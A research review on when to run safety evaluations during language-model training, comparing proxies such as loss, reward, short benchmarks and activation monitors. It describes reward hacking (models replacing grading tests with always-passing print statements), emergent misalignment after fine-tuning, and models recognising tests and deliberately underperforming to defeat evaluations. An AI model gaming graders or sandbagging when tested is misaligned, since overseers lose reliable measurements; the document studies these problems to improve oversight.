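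The condition on data is also hard to meet, because developers change their data between generations and reinforcement learning replaces text prediction with tasks. Late in pre-training, the loss usually changes so little that the relation is hard to estimate. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on one benchmark across 200 checkpoints of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, because the checkpoints covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend appeared in another set of models with a wider range.

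A smaller training run can serve as a proxy for a full one. Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, used small runs at Meta to predict how design changes would affect full-sized recommendation models. They measured their errors against the noise floor, the variation between repeated runs of the same design. On one model, using the small run's result unadjusted gave an average error of 0.87 times the noise floor over 14 changes, though this is less impressive because eight of the changes had effects within the noise floor. On a model that needs about 35 times as much computation per prediction, the errors on three measures were 2.15, 1.75 and 0.95 times the noise floor. The team then brought all three below 1 by fitting learning curves. Recommendation models differ greatly from language agents, but developers of both face the risk that a proxy calibrated on a small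 model will be less accurate on a large one.

*Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) disputes that loss determines ability, even within a single set-up. Wang studied 13 training runs of nanoGPT, a small language model often used for teaching, and claims that states with similar loss went on to develop different abilities. This is plausible, because two models with equal loss can differ in their weights and in the training algorithm's internal memory. But Wang's description of the experiment omits how similar the losses were, how often the abilities diverged and by how much. The paper also draws conclusions about neural networks in general from very small models, so it deserves little weight here.

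### Training reward

Training reward is just as easy to measure, but it captures only success at the developer's chosen tasks, by the grader's standard. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes problems in training runs on one or a few graphics processors. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions using a search tool. The reward gave points for correct answers and for answers that matched the search results, and subtracted points for excessive or repeated searches and for malformed commands. The other parts of the reward counted even when the answer was wrong. At step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. The model was collecting the points that did not require a correct answer, since these were easier to earn.

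A trigger based on reward is more dangerous when the reward stays flat while ability rises. Verma rewrote the search tool description shown to the model and continued training from step 2,000 to step 2,650. Accuracy on held-out questions changed substantially, while the training score barely changed. The loss would not have been a good substitute, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from them and the loss is zero. In one mathematics run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss was zero on 70% of steps, although the model learned steadily from the rest.

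Even when reward and ability moved together, Verma found that the reward lagged real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. In a 2,000-step run divided into 100 units, that is 2.5 to 5 units. Adding this lag to the trigger in the earlier example, with false alarms included, raises its mean detection delay from 2.9 units to between 4.3 and 5.4. Evenly spaced evaluations had a mean delay of 4.6 units, so the lag removes most or all of the trigger's advantage.

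Verma warns that the lag is specific to these runs and suggests that developers measure their own lag by shifting the reward curve against the held-out accuracy curve until the two match best. But two smoothly rising curves match fairly well at many shifts, so the estimate could be imprecise. The book also lists held-out accuracy among the signals that change late, so it is unclear how Verma established when real ability changed.

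The book records one practitioner's small runs, many of them not repeated. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but the table shows it by step 1,000. The book is good evidence that training reward can lag or diverge, but not of how often this happens in large runs.

### Why optimization breaks a proxy

The search agent's reward failed because training was pushing it upwards, and any proxy that guides a search can fail in the same way. In *Janus*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a proxy to measurements of a fluorescent protein and its close variants, then used it unchanged to guide a search for brighter variants. As the search moved away from the original protein, the proxy's score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

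A proxy score is the true value plus an error, and a search for high scores favours candidates with large positive errors. If 1,000 candidates have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. The search also moves into regions where the proxy was never fitted, so its errors there can be much larger than before. Liu and colleagues present the protein search as an illustration and say little about its set-up, but the mechanism does not depend on those details.

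If a developer includes a proxy in the reward, or keeps changing the data and picking checkpoints until the proxy's results look safe, they select for models whose danger the proxy underestimates. The proxy then becomes less likely to trigger a full evaluation when one is needed. A developer can avoid this by using the proxy only to decide when to run full evaluations, not to make training decisions.

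Liu and colleagues address this problem by refitting the proxies as real results arrive. Their system searches for better programs in five fields of science and engineering, such as fast battery charging, where each real evaluation is expensive. It uses proxies only to choose which candidates to evaluate, and it sometimes evaluates a candidate that the proxies have not ranked, much as a floor does. On average, it needed 59% fewer real evaluations to nearly match the final result of a search without proxies. But a more conventional proxy, also refitted on real results, did worse than no proxy in four of the five fields. The searches also used dozens or hundreds of real evaluations, and ten would provide much less data for refitting.

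### Short benchmarks

A short benchmark consists of questions that a model can answer in one go, without tools. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, three in software engineering and one in general assistance. It estimates that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running one of the agent benchmarks once costs about $60 to $600, while 100 short questions cost $0.40 to $12.

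For each agent benchmark, Song and colleagues select 100 questions from 19 short benchmarks, favouring those that rank models in a similar order to the agent benchmark. They then use a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. They tested this on 14 finished models, predicting each one's score using data from the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and put 84% of pairs of models in the right order.

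The errors were small partly because the models scored similarly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the average error was 2.1 points, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61. At that correlation, even perfectly rescaled predictions would have a typical error 79% as large as the error from guessing the average score for every model.

The choice of questions also casts doubt on predicting change during training. Of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified, 65 test visual understanding, although the benchmark involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the strongest models most sharply. Visual questions can help predict coding scores across finished models because a model that is ahead in one ability is often ahead in others. But if a developer trains one model on coding tasks, its agent score could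 rise while its score on visual puzzles stays the same. As with correlations across test items, a strong correlation across models does not guarantee that the two scores change together during training. Song and colleagues propose using their method to monitor checkpoints but did not test this, and they warn that it may be less accurate for models unlike the original 14.

Conventional short benchmarks may miss changes during a training run. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) adapts agent tests to base models, which have completed only pre-training and do not yet follow instructions reliably. In software engineering and online research, these tests still distinguished checkpoints of the same run when conventional benchmarks had almost stopped changing. A rule that triggers safety evaluations when scores on those conventional benchmarks change enough would probably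 not have triggered one then.

Better-designed questions may improve prediction. *APTBench* (2025) gives base models short tests of the skills agents need. Its scores correlated much more strongly with the same models' later SWE-bench Verified results than general benchmark scores did. This again compared different models, but it suggests that a developer should build a proxy from the components of the dangerous task rather than use whichever general benchmark is available.

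Scores on a short benchmark also have sampling noise, which is particularly harmful if a developer acts on the highest score. Verma picked out a checkpoint that had scored 66.7% and 41.7% on about 36 questions from each of two sets. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. A rule that triggers an evaluation at each record score will often be set off by lucky scores like these.

### Forecasts from earlier models and small samples

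Developers can use records of earlier models to roughly estimate a new model's abilities before a run begins. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models. They then used a method that predicts a model's general rating from its release date and its agent score from that rating. They forecast that at the start of 2026, simple agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. Such forecasts could help a developer decide how many evaluations to budget for, but they don't predict when in a run an ability will appear. They also depend heavily on elicitation, as the 33-point gap between the two kinds of agent shows.

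A small test may not produce a single case of a rare behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a given behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. Developers can use that trend to forecast risks across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, for instance a million queries from a test of 1,000. This lets them estimate the risk at one checkpoint with fewer queries, but it does not forecast the risk at later checkpoints, so they would have to repeat it to track how the risk changes during training.

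### Partial credit

Many full evaluations record only whether the model completed a task. A partial-credit score also records how far the model got, which in theory makes it one of the better sources of early warning. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has the same chance of passing each one, and the attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the task |
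|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% |

When the model's chance of completing each step rises from 70% to 80%, a pass-or-fail test with 100 attempts would probably go from no successes to one. Over the same 100 attempts, the average number of steps completed rises by about three standard errors, so the developer would have clear evidence of progress well before the model could complete the task regularly. Counting steps lowers the cost by reducing the number of attempts needed. Each attempt still costs the same unless the developer tests the steps separately.

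The argument fails if one step is much harder than the others. A model might complete 19 steps for most of the run and then suddenly learn the last one. It might also earn partial credit in ways that do not lead to success. In Verma's search agent, replacing all-or-nothing grading with a score for word overlap with the correct answer kept training from stalling. But the model could raise that score by guessing better, and it still often answered from memory when it should have searched. Lourie and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that changing the metric makes some sudden jumps look gradual but not others. Published error figures are lacking for partial credit as a warning of dangerous abilities.

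### Readings of internal activations

Loss and short capability benchmarks are poor proxies for misaligned behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that validation loss during this fine-tuning tracks performance on the task but not the decline in alignment. Of the 12 models fine-tuned on medical data in the study, 11 had a safe stopping point between steps 1 and 4, and the other had none.

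A possible alternative is to measure the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, for each of seven traits, such as honesty or power-seeking, they gave each model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for that trait. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each trait's direction. A statistical model converted the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and flagged the checkpoint if that rate exceeded 6%.

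The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, using three datasets they had not used to fit it. It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% and flagged 16%. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The original monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, so it was not simply detecting that fine-tuning had changed the model.

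The monitor fired in all 24 runs that became dangerous, but it gave little advance warning. It fired before the measured behaviour crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This would still be very useful for scheduling, because a trigger that fires as the crossing happens can reduce the detection delay to little more than the time a full evaluation takes. If the runs were independent, the absence of misses would rule out a miss rate above about 12% at 95% confidence. However, they shared four models and three datasets, so the real evidence is weaker.

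Once calibrated, the monitor takes few resources to run, because it needs no generated answers and no grader. But to calibrate it, Nghiem and colleagues tested the model's behaviour at 624 checkpoints from 48 fine-tuning runs. This was feasible because their test was automated and the models were small. A developer who can run only ten full evaluations could not calibrate the monitor this way.

The calibration also did not always transfer:

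- When the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On a 14-billion-parameter model that it had not been fitted to, the main version missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model reduced the misses to 16%.
- It could not reliably monitor models that were already misaligned at the start, even after refitting.

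Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where many of the relevant changes may occur. Their monitor is promising for frontier developers as a supplement to a minimum number of full evaluations, but the evidence does not justify relying on it alone.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these comparisons rely on the costly test being accurate, which it may not be if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya about OpenAI's o3 model. The rate at which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. The rate does not measure how often awareness changed the model's behaviour, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Still, the rise suggests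 that an evaluation could become less trustworthy during the training run it is meant to monitor.

Test recognition is especially harmful to an adaptive schedule because it can distort both the proxy and the full evaluation. Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 40% to 60% between units 30 and 50, but by unit 50 it recognizes both the short benchmark and the full evaluation as tests and underperforms by 20 points on each, so both scores stay at 40%. The trigger does not fire, and the next floor evaluation matches the proxy, so the developer becomes more confident in the proxy when both measurements are wrong. More frequent evaluations would repeat the error.

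Some proxies are probably less exposed to this problem than others. Ordinary text gives a model little sign that its loss is being measured as a test, and reinforcement learning tends to discourage behaviour that lowers the reward. Nghiem and colleagues measured activations rather than answers partly to reduce the problem, but they did not test their monitor on models that recognize evaluations. A developer can also look for evidence outside tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators search training transcripts for concerning behaviour and monitor the model's use inside the company. If those transcripts show an ability that the full evaluation did not find, the developer should check its elicitation methods before changing its evaluation schedule.

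### The proxies compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. They apply to capabilities, except those for internal activations, which apply to misaligned behaviour.

| Proxy | Predicting level | Predicting change within a run | Warning before a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | Fair if the data stays the same; irregular on most tasks in one large comparison | Fair in pre-training for abilities that improve smoothly | Poor for abilities that appear suddenly |
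| Training reward | Poor outside the trained task | Poor; it lagged ability and sometimes moved the other way | Poor |
| Short benchmarks | Good for ranking finished models, fair for exact scores | Doubtful for general benchmarks; better for questions built around the target task | Little evidence |
| Partial credit | Fair if progress through the steps leads to success | Good in theory, with little evidence | Good in theory, but fails if one step is the obstacle |
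| Internal activations | Good in the calibrated setting, unreliable outside it | Good in the calibrated setting, unreliable outside it | Poor; usually fired at the crossing, not before it |

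## How abruptly safety-relevant behaviour changes during training

Ten evenly spaced evaluations detect any lasting change no later than a tenth of the run after it happens, however sudden it is. But speed still matters, because the evaluation before a sudden change shows no sign of it. Measuring this speed requires testing many checkpoints from one run. Most published studies of this kind used small models or deliberately trained the bad behaviour into the model.

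### Misalignment during fine-tuning

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, twice each with different random seeds. It compared each saved checkpoint with a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code. Alignment declined significantly in seven runs. The table shows the last step before that decline and the last step before a decline in truthfulness on a standard set of questions.

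| Model and seed | Last safe step, alignment | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | No decline |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | No decline |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |

Depending on the run, alignment began to decline between a fifth and nine-tenths of the way through. The decline began 12 steps apart in the two runs of Qwen3-235B, or 30 units on the 100-unit scale used earlier. In the last run in the table, truthfulness began to decline 33 steps before alignment did, so extra evaluations timed to catch one decline would have been badly timed for the other.

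These dates are approximate. The paper reports a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps it lists do not fit that spacing. Each date also depends on a significance test with 720 answers per model, and the same decline might have been detectable earlier with a larger sample.

The change was sharpest in DeepSeek-V3.1. With seed 100, its alignment stayed close to that of the secure-code copy until step 8, then fell sharply, ending about 3 points lower on a ten-point scale. Ten evaluations, one every four steps, would have located this drop to within a tenth of the run. On average, the models had gained 93% of their skill at the training task before alignment declined. But most of the 12 models never became consistently misaligned, so a trigger that fired when task skill levelled off would probably have raised false alarms for many of them.

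In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, with about 700 steps in each phase. They saved the model every five steps and tested some of these checkpoints by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Misalignment rose steeply soon after the first risky phase began. It dropped within five steps (40 training examples) of the switch to safe advice and hardly returned in the second risky phase.

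Such a fast recovery would worry anyone scheduling evaluations, because a problem could disappear between almost any two of them. However, the speed depended on a superficial property of the training data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

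Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change by measuring whether the small set of weights they were training changed direction abruptly. According to them, Turner and colleagues (2025) had found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states in a similar set-up. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, and the spikes did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. A trigger based on this signal would have been unreliable even in the set-up that inspired it.

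Another signal is available before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after fine-tuning from the original model's activations on the test questions. This could help a developer choose which questions to include in an evaluation, but it doesn't predict when the change will happen.

Misalignment can also return after a successful fix. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricted some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning, which suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with further training. A developer that has confirmed a fix with one evaluation therefore still needs later ones.

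### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems for 200 steps and allowed them to rewrite the tests that graded their code. They classified the models' attempts at every step and found the same pattern with five random seeds:

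- Until about step 10, the models often rewrote the tests but failed, because their own code could not pass the new tests either.
- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated training.

By the end, the two models hacked the tests in 99.9% and 78.9% of problems. Evaluations every 20 steps would have caught the successful hacking within a tenth of the run. But the first evaluation, at step 20, would have fallen in the honest period and missed the earlier attempts. The developer could have seen those attempts by testing the model before training, because they were common from the first step. A schedule that starts at unit 10 leaves out this inexpensive and informative test.

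The failed hacking attempts were the earliest warning, and they were visible in the training transcripts. The reward would have been misleading, since it was low during the failed attempts and rose once the hacking worked. Wu and Tang also measured how strongly the models' activations pointed in a direction associated with taking shortcuts. This measure closely tracked the hacking rate, but they did not show that it rose before the hacking rate did.

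The timing of the hacking depended on how often honest attempts succeeded. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, successful hacking came sooner. A change in the difficulty of the training tasks is therefore a good reason to schedule an extra evaluation.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded many more runs (325), mostly in a similar programming environment, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They also classified the attempts at every step, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half were hacks. A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, which also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

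Even runs with identical training settings started hacking at very different times. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight settings ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. If onsets follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation across single runs of roughly 40% of the typical onset. With a typical onset at unit 50, about a third of runs would start hacking before unit 30 or after unit 70.

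The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median onset with an error of 11.3% across eight settings. One setting had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached the onset and all were assigned the final step instead. Without that setting, the error is 12.9%, which is still impressive. However, individual runs still vary around the median, and the simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment.

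The simulator works with log-odds, a scale that helps explain why hacking can seem to take over suddenly. Suppose each step raises the odds of a hack by 10%. The hacking rate then takes about 24 steps to rise from 0.1% to 1%, 25 more to reach 10%, and 23 more to reach 50%. Evaluations every 20 steps, starting when the rate is 1%, would measure rates of about 1%, 6%, 31% and 75%. A typical step in the Deng runs produced 256 attempts, so an automated search of the transcripts would find two or three hacks per step when the rate was 1%, about 48 steps before the onset. The search works only if the developer can recognize the hack, which was easy here because the researchers had planted the loophole.

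Wu and Tang cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking in production training environments can produce more general misalignment. If so, an increase in hacking is a reason to run a full evaluation of misaligned behaviour, even when the hacks seem harmless.

### Awareness of being evaluated

A model's awareness of being evaluated can rise, fall and rise again during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on the open model OLMo-3. The model almost never mentioned being evaluated during pre-training. Mentions became much more common after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and less common after training on pairs of better and worse answers. They increased again after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Aranguri and Bloom had earlier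 found that extending only this last stage roughly doubled the rate.

These results compare whole stages, so they do not show how quickly the rate changed within each one. Similarly, the rise from 2% to over 20% in OpenAI's o3 does not show how gradual the change was. According to Apollo Research, which cites OpenAI's work and Anthropic's system card for its Fable 5 model, reasoning about graders also appears to increase during training.

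Evaluating OLMo-3 at the end of each stage would have been enough to find the rise, the fall and the second rise. Ten evaluations spaced evenly by compute could have missed the first rise and the fall, because pre-training usually takes most of the compute and the next two stages take very little. A developer should therefore decide how many evaluations to run in each stage before spacing them within it.

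### Performance that falls and recovers

Reinforcement learning can also make a model temporarily worse at the task it is learning. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) measured this on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or walking on two legs. They trained small networks with PPO, a standard algorithm, in 30 runs per task. After every update, they tested the network on 500 episodes, far more than would be practical for a language agent.

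The measure compares the current score with the best so far. If the best score is 80, the average so far is 50 and the current score is 65, the network has lost half of the 30 points by which its best score exceeded the average, so the measure is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the current score is at or below the average so far. The median ranged from 0.02 on the easiest task to 0.44 on a walking task, and was generally higher on more complex tasks. Values were highest early in training, but these matter less because a network that has barely begun to improve has little performance to lose.

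The search by halving assumes that capabilities only rise, and falls of this kind weaken that assumption. An evaluation may also test a checkpoint during a dip. If a model has passed a danger threshold once, a lower score at the next evaluation is weak evidence that the danger has gone. The measure captures how deep a fall is but not how long it lasts, so developers cannot use it to work out how many evaluations would be enough to catch each peak.

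The training returns, the equivalent of training reward in language models, tracked these falls poorly. Echevarrieta and colleagues averaged them over the 50 most recent training episodes, which mixed results from several versions of the network. The resulting curve was usually smoother than the true one and often missed a fall or showed it late. As in Verma's language-model runs, a trigger based on reward would have reacted too slowly. Echevarrieta and colleagues suggest using training data to trigger evaluations, but consider finding sufficiently reliable signals an open problem.

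### Jumps created by the measurement

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a smooth rise look like a jump. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured reward hacking on a separate programming benchmark only in the original model, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, but it might have risen steadily or jumped within a few steps. Testing a checkpoint saved midway through reinforcement learning would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a steady rise would put the rate near 10%, while a single jump would leave it near 3% or 17%. A few hundred trials would usually be enough to tell the difference.

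Pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual change look sudden, even when the researcher tests every checkpoint. Rao and colleagues had another language model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. Suppose the average score falls from 90 to 10, by one point per unit of training, and individual answers are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10.

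| Unit of training | Average alignment score | Answers scoring below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | Almost none |
| 20 | 70 | Almost none |
| 40 | 50 | 2% |
| 50 | 40 | 16% |
| 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 70 | 20 | 84% |
| 80 | 10 | 98% |

The average score falls at a constant speed, but most of the rise in the misalignment rate comes between units 40 and 70. A developer that recorded only the rate would see no trend during the first 40 units, even though the average fell by 40 points. Recording the average as well requires nothing extra. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which argued that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly on a continuous measure, but they also point out that alignment has no well-calibrated continuous measure. A score of 50 from an automated judge may not mean the same thing at two checkpoints if the style of the answers has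 changed.

A jump in the pass rate can be dangerous even when a smoother measure changes gradually. If the danger is a working cyberattack, the pass rate is what matters, because an attack that almost works does little damage. In that case, the developer should use the smooth measure to decide when to evaluate and the pass rate to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### How far to concentrate evaluations

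Knowing roughly when a change tends to happen helps less than a developer might expect. Let *f(t)* be the probability density of the onset and *n(t)* the density of evaluations. The average delay after an onset is half the local gap, so the expected delay is

*∫ f(t) / (2n(t)) dt*.

The average delay is smallest when *n(t)* is proportional to the square root of *f(t)*. Suppose the onset follows a bell curve centred on unit 50, with a standard deviation of 20 units, the spread estimated above from the reward-hacking runs. With ten evaluations, the best schedule has an average delay of about 4.3 units, compared with 5 for even spacing. If the standard deviation were only 5 units, the best schedule's average delay would fall to about 1.3 units. With the variation seen so far, even spacing within a training stage is therefore close to the best fixed schedule for detecting a lasting change.

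To be certain of testing a checkpoint during a short-lived episode of a behaviour, one that lasts 5 units, a developer needs 20 evenly spaced evaluations. The early hacking attempts in Wu and Tang's runs lasted about that long. A developer that can run only ten evaluations would have to rely on training transcripts or tests at the start of each stage to detect such episodes.

### Why small and deliberate cases may mislead

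Behaviour may change more slowly in frontier training than in these experiments. In the fine-tuning studies, the misaligned datasets were mainly or entirely harmful examples, and Wu and Tang's models could rewrite the tests for every problem. Frontier developers use many training environments, and a given loophole may exist in only a few. If a model discovers different loopholes at different times, its overall hacking rate could rise gradually even though each hack spreads abruptly. A full evaluation that reports only an average could then miss a sharp change in one environment.

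But larger models may change in ways that small ones do not. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, so a study limited to small models could have missed the effect. A more capable model might also find a working hack immediately, without the failed attempts that gave an early warning in Wu and Tang's runs.

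Behaviour was also easier to measure in these experiments than in a real training run, because the researchers knew what to look for and could classify it automatically, often at every step. A frontier developer may not know in advance which behaviour will emerge, and its full evaluations are too costly to repeat that often. These studies make sudden changes, variable timing and temporary falls plausible enough to allow for in an evaluation schedule, but the speeds measured are not reliable estimates for a frontier run.

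## Experiments and simulations that compare evaluation schedules

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared proxy-guided and evenly spaced schedules of safety evaluations during language model training. The closest evidence comes from studies that looked for the best checkpoint of a run rather than the first dangerous one. Other studies have used uneven schedules without properly testing them against alternatives, or have compared ways to divide trials among test cases rather than among points in training.

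The missing experiment could be done with small models. A researcher could train them, run the costly test at every checkpoint, and then work out what each schedule would have found and when. This would compare all the schedules on the same training runs, and adding another schedule would take almost no extra compute. Some teams may already have suitable records, including Deng and colleagues, who classified reward-hacking attempts at every step.

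The experiment would need many runs, because how soon an evaluation follows a crossing depends largely on chance. In the earlier example, the mean detection delay was 3.6 units for the trigger with a floor and 5 for even spacing. A researcher would need about 90 runs, with one crossing each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs would be feasible with small models but not with frontier ones.

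### Finding the best network in control tasks

Echevarrieta and colleagues used this approach in their study of control tasks. Because they had tested the network after every update, they could compare three ways of choosing a network at any point in a run:

- Keep the latest network.
- Keep the network with the best average return over the 50 most recent training episodes, which requires no extra episodes.
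- Run separate test episodes during training and keep the network that does best on them.

They limited the separate tests to 20% of the resources used for learning. After each update, they estimated the resources the next test would need and ran it only if the total would stay within that limit. Each test had just five episodes.

They rated each choice on a scale from 0, for the lowest score so far, to 1, for the best. For choices made with separate tests, 1 instead stood for the best score that training could have reached if the testing time had gone into further training. If the lowest score is 0, the best so far is 80, and further training would have reached 90, a network chosen this way that scores 72 gets 0.8 instead of 0.9.

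The researchers divided each run into three phases, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase. The separate tests had a median rating of at least 0.75 in all 21, and the other two methods did in 20 each. The methods differed more in direct comparisons, especially when the network had fallen far below its best score. The table gives the share of comparisons in which one method chose a better network than another, grouped by the measure of decline described in the previous section.

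| Decline from the best score | Separate tests beat latest network | Separate tests beat training return | Training return beat latest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

Keeping the latest network is like testing only the final checkpoint, which works well if performance rarely falls. Choosing a network by training return, which is like relying entirely on a proxy, helped when performance had fallen far, but much less than real tests did.

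The researchers also tried testing at fixed intervals. Their software's default is one test every 10,000 interactions with the simulated world, or every 5 to 20 updates, depending on the task. On the two simplest tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs, this was too infrequent and missed good networks, although the 20% limit would have allowed them to test almost every network. On most of the other tasks, testing at the fixed intervals they tried usually exceeded the limit.

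The cost-limited rule therefore did better by testing more often where tests took less computation, not by choosing better moments within a run. It did not use any sign that the network had changed. It also ran a different number of tests from the fixed schedule, so the experiment cannot show whether ten adaptive evaluations would do better than ten evenly spaced ones. The experiment suggests that a developer should set the frequency of evaluations according to their measured cost and update that frequency during the run. In most of these tasks, weak networks took less computation to test because their episodes ended early. Evaluations of language agents may likewise need more computation later in training, as the model gets further into long tasks.

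Under the same limit on total evaluation, longer tests tended to do worse because they left larger gaps between tests. Five episodes were enough to rank the networks in nearly the same order as 500, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.98, depending on the task. This agrees with the earlier calculation that small, frequent evaluations work well when preparing a checkpoint takes few resources. But Echevarrieta and colleagues chose five episodes and the 20% limit because these settings did best on the same runs, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

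Missing a brief peak also matters little in a search for the best network if a later network does equally well, but that peak may be exactly what a safety evaluation is meant to detect.

### Choosing checkpoints of language models

Echevarrieta and colleagues leave proxy triggers to future work, but cite one study as a possible starting point, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models with up to a billion parameters on mathematics problems. They saved ten checkpoints over 1,000 steps and tried to pick the best one using only the training records.

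Their method uses the rewards on the hardest recent questions instead of the average reward. For each question in the last 100 steps before a checkpoint, it calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own answer. It then averages the rewards on the few per cent of questions with the highest uncertainty. Training already produces these numbers, so the proxy needs no additional model runs.

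In the runs trained on grade-school problems, the researchers tested the chosen checkpoints of all three models on four benchmarks. Of these 12 comparisons, their method did better than choosing by average training reward in eight and worse in one. It did better than keeping the last checkpoint in eight and worse in four. These results come from three runs per model, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. One of the largest, 5 points, amounts to two or three questions on a 50-question benchmark. The researchers also set the share of hard questions separately for each model, which may have helped their method.

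Developers can still use the method to get more information from data they already have. An average reward can stay flat while the model learns its first few hard tasks, because those tasks are a small part of the total. A developer could track rewards on the hardest tasks separately and test whether those rewards rise before a dangerous capability does. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, and their proxy can still fail if the model earns reward without doing the task.

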